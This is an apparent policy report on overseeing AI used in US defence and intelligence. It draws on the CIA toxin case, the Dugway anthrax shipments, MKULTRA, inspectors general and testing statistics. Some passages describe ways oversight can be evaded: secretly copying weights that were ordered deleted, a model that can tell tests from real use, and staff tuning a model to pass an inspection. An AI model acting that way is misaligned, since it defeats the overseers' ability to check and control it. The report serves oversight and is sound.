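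Senator Robert Morgan thought his colleagues were blaming the wrong man. Nixon had asked the defence secretary to recommend how to dispose of the stocks, and Morgan had seen no sign that the secretary ever did. In January 1973 a National Security Council committee was still telling the president that disposal was only "virtually complete". Morgan's criticism of the order is fair, but it doesn't explain why Gordon kept quiet. Gordon called the toxin's status a "gray area", and he could have asked a superior or the CIA's lawyers about it. He testified that no one had thought to consult a lawyer, because they saw the question as technical.

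Sayre Stevens, who led the CIA's inquiry in 1975, found no evidence of a secret counter-order. He thought the scientists were so impressed by how hard the toxin was to make that they "simply could not bear to have it destroyed". Nobody did any research with it in the next five years. The same temptation could easily arise with AI. If a director ordered an intelligence agency to delete a model that was expensive to train, an engineer who believed the agency would want it back someday could copy the weights and then delete the original as ordered. An inspector who checked only the original would find it gone. Copying the weights would also be easier than keeping the toxin, which meant diverting a delivery and finding room in a freezer.

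The toxin came to light because the CIA's leaders kept asking their staff to report anything questionable. Director James Schlesinger first did so in 1973, and Colby repeated the request several times. In late April 1975 an officer who had not been directly involved mentioned the Fort Detrick project, and a search turned up the toxin on May 20. But asking staff was not a reliable method. Stevens said he had not pursued the programme as hard as he should have because the people he first questioned had stressed the wrong parts of it. Colby could not promise that no other officer had a similar store.

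By the time of the hearings, CIA employees had to sign an annual statement telling them to report improper activities to the director or the inspector general. Colby had not yet disciplined anyone, although at least one of the people responsible still worked for the agency. He welcomed supervision by Congress and the White House because he expected it to make the agency's own managers supervise more closely. Helms, the director in 1970, had full authority over the branch involved, but he didn't know it was doing anything he needed to stop.

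### Live anthrax from Dugway

The Army's laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground, a test site in Utah, supplied killed anthrax to government and commercial laboratories working on protection against biological attack. Its staff tested every batch for surviving spores and issued a "death certificate" if they found none. According to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), the laboratory certified 86 batches between 2004 and 2015. On May 22, 2015, a private company told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, that it had found live spores in a shipment. Dugway still had 33 of the batches, and new tests found low concentrations of live spores in 17 of them.

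The known number of recipients kept growing. A Pentagon review in July 2015 counted 86 outside laboratories, according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*. (The number of batches was also 86, by coincidence.) Defense One's *You're Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015) reported that the laboratories were in eight countries and that officials were monitoring 21 people. By December the Army's count had reached 194 laboratories, in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. The Army called the shipments a serious breach of regulations but concluded that they had not endangered public health. In July, Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work had called the affair "a massive institutional failure", according to USFK's *Work Vows DoD's Live Anthrax Incident 'Will Never Happen Again'* (2015).

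The two investigations disagreed about whether staff had followed the rules. The July review, which Inside Defense quoted at length, could not identify a single root cause. It said that personnel "appear to have followed their own protocols correctly" and blamed the protocols, including the one for detecting survivors. The Army's December report agreed that the protocols were poor and noted that each military laboratory had its own. But it also found that Dugway's staff did not always follow the rules, and that some had manipulated or carelessly produced important records, including death certificates. The December finding is more convincing because the Army had asked that team to investigate individual conduct and had no obvious reason to invent misconduct by its own people.

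The Army investigators found repeated earlier safety incidents at Dugway, some involving shipments to customers, and traced what they called a culture of complacency back to at least 2008. Instead of investigating, Dugway's leaders blamed outsiders or played down the incidents in their reports to higher headquarters. The reports headquarters received therefore came from the people whom an honest account would have embarrassed.

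Inspections did not make up for this. Inspectors came only every two or three years and announced their visits, so laboratories prepared carefully and cut back their work with dangerous agents during them. The inspectors read the written procedures and checked the building's condition, but did not review how the laboratory produced its samples. Staff cuts had also left people at Dugway with extra duties, and managers had put too little money and effort into quality control. When the Army's own team visited in August 2015, it found contamination outside the containment equipment. Within days the CDC, which regulates select agents, suspended the laboratory's registration to hold any of them.

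The Army report named twelve people the service should consider holding accountable: five leaders (two of them former commanders of Dugway), four staff responsible for oversight, and three technicians. But it concluded that no individual or institution was directly responsible for the shipments. The investigators could not tell whether the original tests had missed live spores or whether damaged spores had recovered in storage, so they could not say that better conduct would have prevented the accident.

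### What a clean test can prove

A laboratory can test every batch and still send out live spores, partly because it tests only a sample of each batch. If staff test a fraction *f* of a batch in which *s* live spores remain, spread at random, each spore has a chance of 1 − *f* of being in the untested part. The chance that the test misses all of them is (1 − *f*)^*s*. If staff test 5% of a batch with ten live spores, the chance that the batch passes is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

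| Live spores in the batch | Chance of missing all, testing 5% | Chance of missing all, testing 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 75% |
| 10 | 60% | 6% |
| 100 | 0.6% | practically zero |

These figures are illustrative, not Dugway's own. They show that a small sample will catch a batch that has gone badly wrong but will often miss one that is only slightly wrong. They are also optimistic, because they assume the test detects every live spore in the sample. If it detects only half of them, the chance of missing all ten at 5% rises from 60% to about 78%.

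A long run of clean results can be a reason for suspicion. If each of Dugway's 17 bad batches had contained ten surviving spores, and staff had tested 5% of each batch with a perfect test, the chance of all 17 passing would have been about 1 in 6,000. All 17 did pass, so either the tests were much weaker than in this example, there were very few spores to find at the time, or the records left out batches that had failed and been redone. An overseer could have learned more by slipping a known bad sample in among the good ones than by reading another 86 certificates. The same method works for AI. An overseer can give testers a model with a deliberately planted flaw and see whether they find it.

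The corresponding calculation for AI starts with a model that has passed all *n* of its trials. If the trials are independent and the model's true chance of failing each one is *p*, its chance of passing them all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect record. For large *n* the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but passing the trials does not show that.

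Suppose a model that selects people for surveillance makes no serious mistakes in 1,000 trials. At 95% confidence, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 mistakes if an agency ran it on a million people. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the agency would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

The bound also depends on the trials being independent and resembling real use. A tester who writes 100 scenarios and rewords each of them ten times has 1,000 results, but they may be little stronger as evidence than 100 independent trials, for which the bound is 3%. In war, an enemy will search for inputs that make the model fail, so its average failure rate on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to how it will perform. If the model can distinguish tests from real use, even millions of trials without a failure may be weak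 evidence of how it will behave in real use. And if the agency retrains the model, for example to reduce its refusals, some of the old results may no longer apply.

AI models are easier to test than anthrax in one respect, because testing a model does not use it up, as it does a spore sample. The Army investigators pointed out that the only way to guarantee that a batch of spores was dead was to test all of it, which would leave nothing to ship. An agency can test a model as often as its resources allow, but it can never test every possible input, because there is no end to them.

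Federal regulations required any laboratory with even one live anthrax spore to register. The Army investigators called this standard "statistically unattainable" and suggested allowing amounts too small to infect anyone. The Army had an interest in a looser rule, but it was right about the statistics. Requiring zero encourages staff to certify something they cannot know. A commander learns much more from an AI test report that gives the number of trials, how the testers chose them and the resulting bound on the failure rate than from a certificate that says the system is safe.

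### NSPM-11 and the chain of command

The Trump administration's policy for AI in defence and intelligence relies mainly on internal oversight. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, tells agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to adapt commercial or open-source models. If commercial products are unsuitable, agencies may develop their own. The systems must be reliable and controllable, and agencies may not use them for unlawful surveillance, to censor free speech or to embed ideological bias. "Commanders, directors, and heads of agencies" are responsible for meeting the obligations on civil liberties and privacy.

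NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, a memorandum President Biden issued in October 2024. NSM-25 came with a framework that banned certain uses of AI, singled out high-impact uses for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy advocacy group EPIC objects that the new memorandum has nothing comparable and gives agencies little idea of how to protect people's rights. EPIC also criticises the new memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", since constitutional protections cover many noncitizens too.

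The White House argues that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" while rivals pressed ahead. It also says Americans trust the military because an unbroken chain of command runs from elected leaders to the troops. There is a good practical argument for relying on this chain of command. A commander usually has the clearances and authority to switch a system off immediately, while an outside reviewer may have neither. Making one named person responsible also makes it harder for everyone involved to blame the software or each other.

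*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate essays by two former officials, both of whom see merit in the memorandum. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, and says that experts from both parties have long wanted humans to remain accountable for military AI. His main doubt is whether anyone trusts this White House to apply the policy. He argues that this kind of accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum combines speed with safeguards. But he points out that it does not settle whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful use. Both want Congress to be involved, and Nguyen would write the main safeguards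 into law.

The CIA and Dugway both had a chain of command. Helms could have ordered a search of the storeroom, and Dugway's commanders could have stopped the shipments at any time during the decade. Making them more accountable would have helped only if it had also made them look for failures. It might even have discouraged them from looking, because a commander who will be blamed for a failure has a reason not to search for one and to describe it mildly when it turns up, as Dugway's leaders did.

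Under the 2024 framework, which Trump abolished, agencies were expected to carry out the risk practices themselves, so it was not outside oversight. But it did provide written rules. An auditor can check whether an agency is using AI in a way the rules prohibit or has skipped a required assessment. A general duty to act consistently with the law is much harder to audit, especially when the agency's own lawyers interpret the law in secret.

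NSPM-11 left much of the detail for later. It gave officials 90 days, until early September 2026, to write a policy for governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements, and to issue a classified annex. The Pentagon had the same deadline to update its directive on autonomous weapons. A month later, the head of the National Security Agency and the director of national intelligence were to submit standard testing methods to two White House officials, for publication "where appropriate". These documents could restore some of what the 2024 framework contained. But agencies that use the models would write the tests, and the review would be inside the executive branch.

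The memorandum requires an agency's head to personally report to the White House, in writing and within 30 days, any exception that lets the agency keep working with a company that has repeatedly violated the policy. The published text has no similar rule for an AI system that fails. It defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term again.

It also reduces the power of the one outsider likely to know a model well, the company that supplies it. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is partly reasonable, since soldiers should not have to worry that a supplier will switch off their equipment during a battle. However, a company that learned its model was being misused could do little except complain, and it would risk losing its contract if it complained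 too often.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

For more than four decades, the Pentagon's own Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation has overseen trials of weapons under realistic conditions, independently of the commanders who want a system and the officials who buy it. On May 27, 2025, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to cut its workforce and immediately eliminate any functions that were redundant or not required by law. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the results a year later at the request of a Senate committee.

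The reorganisation streamlined some processes and created a technical director and a section for space and strategic warfare. But GAO found that it reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list in 2025. Many of the lost jobs belonged to action officers, who assess individual programmes. Those who remained told the auditors that they had been given more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They said this made weapons more likely to reach the troops with undocumented shortcomings.

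Some of the damage came from less obvious changes. Work stopped on a support contract, which disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. The office also lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes. An official with the clearance and legal authority to read a test report may still be unable to read it because there is no suitable room.

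Action officers also worried that the armed services could avoid some tests by using a faster purchasing route, known as the middle tier of acquisition, which GAO reports is growing. Their concern is not a finding that any service has done so. But NSPM-11 also requires faster purchasing for AI, and the fewer people there are to examine each programme, the more easily one can go ahead with little testing.

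The office oversees weapons, so it would mostly encounter AI built into them, such as in a missile that recognises its own targets. It has no role in the CIA's models. Even for weapons, it can see the limits of a test only if someone has time to ask how many trials there were, who picked the conditions and what happened to the runs that went badly. By June 2026 the office was analysing its staffing and workload because members of Congress had asked about them.

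## Inspectors general

At Dugway and the CIA, senior officials depended on reports from the people who had made the mistakes. An inspector general is meant to give such officials and Congress a separate account. In 1963 the CIA's inspector general uncovered drug experiments on unwitting Americans, and the agency stopped them. Congress has since given inspectors general legal powers and protections that he lacked, but in January 2025 President Trump dismissed many of them in one evening. Their public reports on military AI have so far covered policies and plans rather than how well the models work.

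### How a review works

Congress created the modern system with the Inspector General Act of 1978. The president appoints the inspectors of the large departments with the Senate's consent, and must choose them without regard to party, for their integrity and their ability in fields such as auditing, law and investigation. An inspector answers only to the head of the department or the next in rank, and neither may normally stop the inspector from starting or finishing a review.

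The CIA was at first outside this system, and its director chose its inspectors. Congress changed this in 1989, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the money to fund Nicaraguan rebels. The president now appoints the CIA's inspector, and the Senate confirms the appointment.

An inspector general can begin a review because Congress orders it, someone complains, the agency's leaders request it or the inspector decides it is needed. The Office of the Intelligence Community Inspector General covers all 18 US intelligence organisations. Its *Semiannual Report* (2026) marks most of its projects as either required by Congress or chosen by the office. The exceptions are reviews of other inspectors' offices, which government auditing standards require. One of the chosen projects, an inspection of an emergency-planning unit, began with information from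 the office's hotline.

The inspectors then notify the agency. A typical notice, the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), states the objective and lists the offices the inspectors will visit. It gives officials five days to name one contact who knows the subject and another senior enough to deal with the inspectors' leaders. It also cites the 1978 Act, which gives inspectors access to any staff and material they consider necessary.

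The inspectors interview staff and collect documents. An audit must meet GAO's standards of evidence, while an evaluation follows more flexible standards and is often quicker. The inspectors send a draft to the agency and usually print its reply in the final report. Each recommendation then gets a status. The Pentagon's inspectors call a recommendation "resolved" once managers have agreed to it or proposed a suitable remedy, and "closed" only after confirming that managers have done the work.

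The report goes to the agency's leaders. Every six months the inspector also sends Congress a summary of the office's work through the agency head, who may add comments. The inspector can report an especially serious problem to the agency head immediately, and the agency head then has seven days to forward the report to Congress.

An inspector general cannot order an agency to do anything. If managers ignore a recommendation, it stays open until they act or Congress makes them, which can take years. The *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) from the Office of Inspector General at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses images from satellites and aircraft, shows 11 recommendations from earlier periods still open at the end of March 2026, not counting those about the agency's accounts and information security. The oldest dated from July 2022.

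One of the 11 came from a September 2025 alert about unauthorised software on the agency's networks. The inspectors wanted an immediate plan to remove the programs or test them for vulnerabilities. Managers investigated how the software got there and planned controls to prevent a repeat, but six months later the recommendation about the programs themselves was still open.

### The security exception

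The Pentagon's inspector general has less independence in secret matters than in others. Under the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General of the Department*, the defence secretary has authority over any review that needs information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, certain criminal investigations related to national security, or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The secretary may stop such a review, deny access to information or block a subpoena if he decides that national security requires it.

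The inspector must then report this to several congressional committees within 30 days, and the secretary has another 30 days to send them his reasons. The CIA's director has a similar power but must explain its use to the intelligence committees within seven days.

This exception is defensible. Inspectors asking questions about a raid planned for next week could endanger the people taking part. The secretary also has to explain himself to Congress, including members of the opposing party, which gives him a reason not to use the power just to avoid embarrassment.

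But the five categories cover a large share of government AI development. A model that sorts intercepted messages is an intelligence matter, and one that helps choose targets may involve operational plans. The secretary also has to tell Congress only when he formally uses his power. Congress won't hear about it if he informally discourages a review and the inspector drops the idea.

The same law lets the Pentagon's inspector subpoena witnesses who are not federal employees, after giving the attorney general seven days' notice. This could be useful for AI, because an engineer at the company that adapted a model may know more about its weaknesses than the officers who use it. But the secretary could block a subpoena that required access to intelligence information.

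### MKULTRA

MKULTRA was a CIA programme to find chemical, biological and radiological materials that could control human behaviour. Allen Dulles, the agency's director, approved it in April 1953, waived the usual rules for contracts and accounting, and exempted it from audit, although the agency allowed limited audits within the first year. Sidney Gottlieb guided the programme from the start and later decided to end the CIA's project at Fort Detrick.

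The CIA's inspector general had several early chances to discover the worst abuses. In November 1953, Gottlieb and a colleague put LSD in the after-dinner drinks of a group of Army and CIA scientists and told them only afterwards. One of them, Frank Olson, became severely depressed and fell to his death from a New York hotel window nine days later. Dulles sent Gottlieb and another official critical letters, but his deputy made sure they knew the letters were not reprimands.

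The inspector general reviewed a report on an MKULTRA project on the same day that Dulles signed those letters, according to *Testing And Use Of Chemical And Biological Agents By The Intelligence Community*, a chapter of the Church Committee's final report. One of the project's stated purposes was to observe unwitting people being questioned after they had been drugged. The committee found no evidence that anyone ended the project.

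In 1957 the inspector's staff surveyed the division that ran MKULTRA and again missed these tests. A later memo from the CIA Inspector General, *Kennedy Committee Interest in IG Surveys of OTS*, notes that the survey nevertheless mentioned the programme's drug work several times. The survey also warned that the agency had to hide its "unethical and illicit activities" from the American public. The inspector evidently knew enough to worry about a scandal but did not find out who the CIA was drugging.

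In the spring of 1963, John Vance, a member of the CIA Inspector General's staff, learned of the tests during another survey of the division. The Inspector General's *Report of Inspection of MKULTRA* (1963) went to the director that July in a single copy. It described an informal arrangement with the Bureau of Narcotics under which federal agents had secretly given drugs to people on the West Coast since 1955 and on the East Coast since 1961. Some of the subjects were informers or suspected criminals, but the agents had chosen others from every social class. Several subjects fell ill for hours or days, and at least one went to hospital. The agents had no scientific training and could only make discreet inquiries afterwards.

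The inspectors had trouble checking even basic facts. They would normally have started with a list of the substances and then read the file on each, but some MKULTRA files contained almost nothing. Only two people in the division knew the whole programme, and they had not written most of it down. Nobody kept records of how the tests were planned or approved. The inspectors therefore had to rely heavily on the people they were inspecting.

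The inspector recommended ending the tests on unwitting people in the United States. He acknowledged that they endangered citizens' rights and interests, but he argued mainly that exposure of the tests could seriously damage the CIA. He did not object to such experiments everywhere, noting that some testing on foreigners was already under way and that CIA agents overseas seemed better placed than narcotics officers to do it realistically.

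In May 1963 Richard Helms, then in charge of covert operations, told the inspector that he had briefed John McCone, the new director, and that McCone "indicated no disagreement", so the testing would continue. The agency suspended the tests after the inspector's report, but Helms argued for resuming them that December. He raised the matter twice more in 1964, finally asking McCone either to restart the tests or to cancel them for good. McCone did neither, and the agency disciplined nobody.

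The programmes also stayed secret after the inspection. The Senate committee found no evidence that the CIA had ever told Congress, or anyone in the executive branch outside the agencies involved, about them. In January 1973 Gottlieb's staff destroyed the MKULTRA files on his instructions, with Helms's approval. As a result, the CIA could no longer trace the people it had drugged and offer them medical help.

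The inspector's report survived and became the main record of what the CIA had done. CIA director Stansfield Turner said that most of what investigators had known in 1975 came from it, at a hearing published as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977). In 1977 a CIA employee answering freedom-of-information requests found seven more boxes of mostly financial papers. These had escaped destruction because a budget office had sent them to storage under its own name. The boxes covered 149 MKULTRA subprojects, and the CIA identified six that had involved drug tests on unwitting people.

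MKULTRA is good evidence that an internal inspector with no power to give orders can stop dangerous research by persuading the right senior officials. But the inspector did so eight years after the arrangement with the narcotics bureau began, and nearly ten years after Olson's death. Today's law would require a CIA inspector to report a discovery like this to Congress as well as to the director, but it would do less about the missing records. If an intelligence agency kept no record of how it had altered an AI model, or why it had approved the model for use, an inspector today would be in much the same position as Vance and his colleagues.

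### Consent at Edgewood

The Army gave LSD to more than 1,000 soldiers who had volunteered for chemical warfare experiments. In field trials it also interrogated 16 people who did not know they had taken the drug. Unlike the CIA scientists, the Army's researchers worked under a detailed written rule about consent.

Defence secretary Charles Wilson had issued the rule on February 26, 1953. His memorandum adopted the Nuremberg Code, the principles for human experiments that American judges set out after trying Nazi doctors. Researchers had to tell volunteers the purpose and dangers of an experiment and get their written consent in front of a witness. The secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force also had to approve the research.

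The Wilson memorandum was top secret and stayed classified until 1975. The Army passed on the memorandum's requirements in its own instructions, so secrecy doesn't excuse the researchers. But soldiers at Edgewood, their families, lawyers and reporters could not have read the memorandum and objected that the Army was violating it.

The Army's inspector general compared the experiments with these rules in *Use of Volunteers in Chemical Agent Research* (1976). The inspectors found that volunteers often knew too little about what they would be taking to give informed consent. Because the rules set a precise standard, this finding was much firmer than a general complaint about ethics would have been. But the experiments had already ended, so the review could help only with compensation and future rules.

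Harold Blauer died in January 1953 after researchers at a New York psychiatric institute, working under an Army contract, injected him with a synthetic relative of mescaline. The Army inspector did not report on his death until October 1975, more than 22 years later.

The classified annex that NSPM-11 requires for AI could have the same weakness as the Wilson memorandum. An inspector with the right clearance could check an agency's conduct against the annex, but a person whom an AI system had wrongly selected for surveillance could not, and a company supplying the model might not be able to either.

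### Inspecting the laboratory inspectors

After Dugway shipped live anthrax, the Pentagon's inspector general examined how the department supervised its biological laboratories. *Evaluation of DoD Biological Safety and Security Implementation* (DODIG-2016-078, 2016) found that the department had not managed or inspected its select-agent laboratories as federal rules required. The services also used inconsistent standards to inspect their laboratories.

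The inspector general could compare the services because the office covers the whole department, while the Army's investigators had looked mainly at the Army. But the office had not discovered the live anthrax, and reading Dugway's death certificates would not have revealed it.

Checking how well others inspect is still useful, and it takes less scientific equipment than a laboratory test. An inspector general could do the same for AI by comparing how the Army, Navy and Air Force test similar models. Their records would show if one service ran thousands of trials while another relied on the supplier's claims.

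### What inspectors have reported on AI

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2024) covers only the strategy and policy of that office, now the Super Intelligence Office. The inspectors had also planned to examine the AI products the office bought and developed, but they narrowed the review after finding enough problems with strategy and policy. They said they would consider a later review of the products. They interviewed officials and read documents, but did not test any AI system.

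They found that the office still lacked a charter. The deputy defence secretary had wanted a directive by June 1, 2022, defining the office's responsibilities, but two years later it was still a draft. More than 60 official documents assigned duties to the four organisations that had merged to form the office, and the new drafts would cancel or absorb only six of those documents. The office and the Pentagon's chief information officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and therefore about who was responsible for parts of it.

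Missing paperwork can be connected to more serious problems, such as a model that misidentifies targets. If nobody has settled which office is responsible for a system, officials in each may assume that the other has checked it. Still, the evaluation is weak evidence about safety. The inspectors' stated concern was that the department might not be getting "the full benefits of AI", and they could have reached all their findings without knowing whether any model worked.

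The AI office argued that it already had guidance for carrying out its strategy, and gave the inspectors a finished version. The inspectors closed their recommendation about the guidance but left open the one about the charter and an accompanying instruction. That recommendation was apparently still open in June 2026, four years after the original deadline, since the inspectors' follow-up on open recommendations included the 2024 report.

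With Maven, the inspectors came closer to reviewing a working system. In September 2024 the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* announced a review with NGA's inspector general. NGA had taken over the part of Maven that detects and tracks objects and people in imagery. According to DefenseScoop's *Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA's Maven integration*, the Pentagon's inspectors started the review on their own initiative after assessing risks across the department, so it didn't depend on a complaint or a leak.

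The final report came out 17 months later, on February 10, 2026, and is classified. NGA's inspectors published a short summary, in which they credited the agency with "significant progress" in bringing Maven into its work and supplying it to military users. But the agency had no formal process for prioritising, standardising and maintaining AI capabilities. The inspectors recommended a documented process with milestones, a maintenance plan and a way for users to submit requests.

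The summary gives no error rates and mentions no independent test of the software, though the classified version may contain both. The secrecy was also inconsistent. The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* (2026), the Pentagon's public entry for the report, lists one open recommendation and gives its text only as "Report is Classified". NGA's inspectors had printed a recommendation from the same evaluation in full.

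On June 29, 2026, the Pentagon's inspectors announced the follow-up, which will determine whether officials have carried out the recommendations of five earlier reports. Two concern quantum technologies. The other three are the 2024 evaluation, the Maven report and a classified 2023 report on how defence intelligence agencies use software that processes human language. The announcement contains no findings. Because the follow-up is about past recommendations, it might not catch a new danger in a model that an agency has adopted since those reports.

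Inspectors may have examined other AI projects in secret. The public page for the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Classified program FY 24-1* (2025) gives a title and a number, and states that no redacted version is available. It does not indicate whether the programme involves AI. Members of Congress with the right clearances may be able to read such a report, but outsiders cannot tell what the inspectors concluded.

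### The dismissals of 2025

On January 24, 2025, four days after taking office, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. They included the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, whose office had published its evaluation of the AI office ten weeks earlier. Nothing suggests that the evaluation led to his dismissal, since Trump also dismissed inspectors general at departments with no connection to military AI.

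A president may remove an inspector general, but a 2022 law requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal. Trump gave neither, and eight of the inspectors he dismissed sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate them because he could then have given Congress the required notice and dismissed them again 30 days later. The law therefore entitles inspectors only to a month's delay and an explanation, and the ruling gives a president little reason to comply.

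An inspector general who expects to lose the job after a critical report has a reason to pick politically safer subjects. The damage would be hard to measure, because nobody publishes a list of the reviews that inspectors chose not to start. Defenders of the president's power to remove inspectors argue that they belong to the executive branch, so an elected president should be able to choose them. Earlier presidents also removed inspectors. Ronald Reagan dismissed all of those he inherited in 1981, though he later rehired some.

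Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then changed how the Pentagon inspector general's office handles complaints. On September 30, 2025, he told senior officers that critics had turned the office into a weapon, and he promised to end anonymous and repeated complaints. The new time limits and early screening could help officers whose careers stall during baseless investigations. But someone working on a compartmented AI project may be one of only a few people who could have made a given complaint, and removing anonymity would put that person at risk.

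The dismissals did not silence the inspectors' staff, at least in the cases the public can see. In December 2025 the Department of War Office of Inspector General published a report criticising Hegseth's own use of the messaging app Signal to discuss a military strike, and it later finished the Maven evaluation. The office's new name is a secondary title that changes none of its legal powers. The NGA Office of Inspector General reported no attempts by the agency to interfere with its independence between April and September 2025.

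### The intelligence community's inspector

An inspector confined to one agency can miss dangers that arise between agencies. The Church Committee thought the CIA's failure to tell the Army about Olson's death may have led the Army to start a series of needless and potentially lethal LSD trials. In 2010 Congress created an inspector general for the whole intelligence community, with authority over the programmes for which the director of national intelligence is responsible. Those programmes cost roughly $100 billion and involve about 120,000 people.

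By law, this inspector is entitled to better access than almost any other overseer, including "direct access" to all the information the office needs, regardless of classification or compartment. But the inspector's office reported in 2026 that it had faced "substantive delays" in getting information. It has no technical means of its own to reach most records outside the director's office, so it often has to request them through units that may be close to the people under review, or even led by them. The inspector said this created opportunities for "concealment or obstruction".

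This is an unusually frank description of the difference between having a legal right of access and having a working computer account. The office that wrote it wants more authority and money for new systems, so it had a motive to stress the difficulty. But the problem is plausible, and the inspector sent Congress further details in a classified version.

By March 2026 the inspector general, Christopher Fox, had merged the office's six divisions into four. Audits and inspections now share a division, as do investigations and the hotline, and a small new branch handles urgent reviews. Fox says the change has already freed people for work the office chooses itself. This can't be confirmed from the published figures because staffing details are classified, although the report mentions "critical staffing challenges" among the lawyers.

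The office's earlier work on how the director's staff use AI led Congress to put several new AI provisions into the intelligence authorisation act for 2026. But none of the office's 12 projects under way in March 2026 had AI as its stated subject, although one was an inspection of an undisclosed "sensitive" programme that could involve AI.

### What an inspector would need to examine a model

An inspector would first need a complete list of an agency's AI systems, including compartmented ones. The inspector could start with the agency's own list but should check it for omissions. Financial records are probably a good place to look, because the surviving MKULTRA boxes held payment records that a budget office had kept after scientists destroyed the research files. Adapting a large model takes expensive computing and usually a contract, so an inspector could compare the bills with the list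 and ask about any spending that matches no known project.

For each important system, inspectors would need the raw test results, records of failures in use, an account of how the agency had changed the model, and the ability to run the model themselves. The 1978 Act covers records and other materials, and a model's weights are a file, so there is a strong argument that inspectors may demand them. To use the weights, inspectors would also need suitable computers and people who know what to test. Congress could settle any doubt about inspectors' authority by stating that access to an AI system includes the right to test it.

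Inspectors would need more than an ordinary user's account to test a model. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A person typing one question a minute would need 500 hours. Inspectors could run the trials much faster with automated access and a set of questions whose correct answers they already knew.

Giving inspectors their own copy of a secret model would create another copy that spies could steal. Inspectors could instead test the model on the agency's secure machines, as long as they kept the test questions secret from the project's staff and controlled the logs. Otherwise the staff could adjust the model to pass, or leave out embarrassing results.

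The inspectors would also have to know that the model in service was the one they had tested. They could record a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's files that will almost certainly change if anyone alters them. If they computed the hash again on the working system six months later and it matched, the weights would be the same. The check should include the model's standing instructions and the filters around it, because changing those can alter its behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

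Few auditors or criminal investigators can do this work, but inspectors already hire outside specialists. NGA's inspector pays an independent accounting firm to audit the agency's accounts and another firm to assess its information security. An inspector could hire AI testers with security clearances in the same way. But many of the best candidates work for companies that sell models to the government, so the inspector would have to keep them from testing products made by their employers or close competitors.

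Financial auditing is another useful precedent. The auditors of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence both declined to give an opinion for fiscal year 2025 because they could not get enough evidence. Both agencies' inspectors general published that result. AI testers could also decline to give an opinion, and say so publicly, when an agency withholds a model, its logs or the computers needed to run it. Congress would then know that no independent tester had been able to examine the system, and the agency could not present an incomplete review as a pass.

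## Outside auditors and independent regulators

An outside auditor such as GAO can only report on an agency, while an independent regulator can also refuse it a licence or stop its work. American laboratories that hold select agents, including the military's, have answered to a regulator since 2003. In 2019 that regulator stopped the Army's leading biological institute from working with select agents for months. No outside regulator has the same power over AI in the defence and intelligence agencies.

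### How the select agent programme works

The CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. A laboratory that wants to keep a select agent must state which agents it wants, who will handle them, in which rooms and for what work. Inspectors visit to check the answers, and the laboratory gets its certificate once it meets the rules. The FBI checks the records of everyone who will have access. The certificate covers only the work described in the application, so a laboratory must amend it before taking on a new agent or project. In 2024 the programme approved 960 changes to registrations and carried out 196 inspections. At the end of that year it oversaw 230 organisations, 13% of them federal.

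The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* describes how the regulator can match the penalty to the danger. For a small breach, the laboratory corrects the fault. For a more dangerous one, inspectors can stop work in a single room or by a single scientist while other work continues. They suspend the laboratory's whole registration if the danger is imminent, and can cancel it if the laboratory cannot or will not comply. Denying inspectors access to a site or its records is also a serious breach. The Division of Select Agents and Toxins, the CDC's part of the programme, lists fines of up to $500,000 per violation for an organisation and prison terms of up to five years.

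A suspension takes effect at once. *Suspension of Registration* (2021), a Federal Select Agent Program letter to a laboratory whose name is redacted, ordered all work with select agents to "cease immediately". The laboratory had to store its stocks securely but did not have to destroy them, so it could resume work after fixing the problem.

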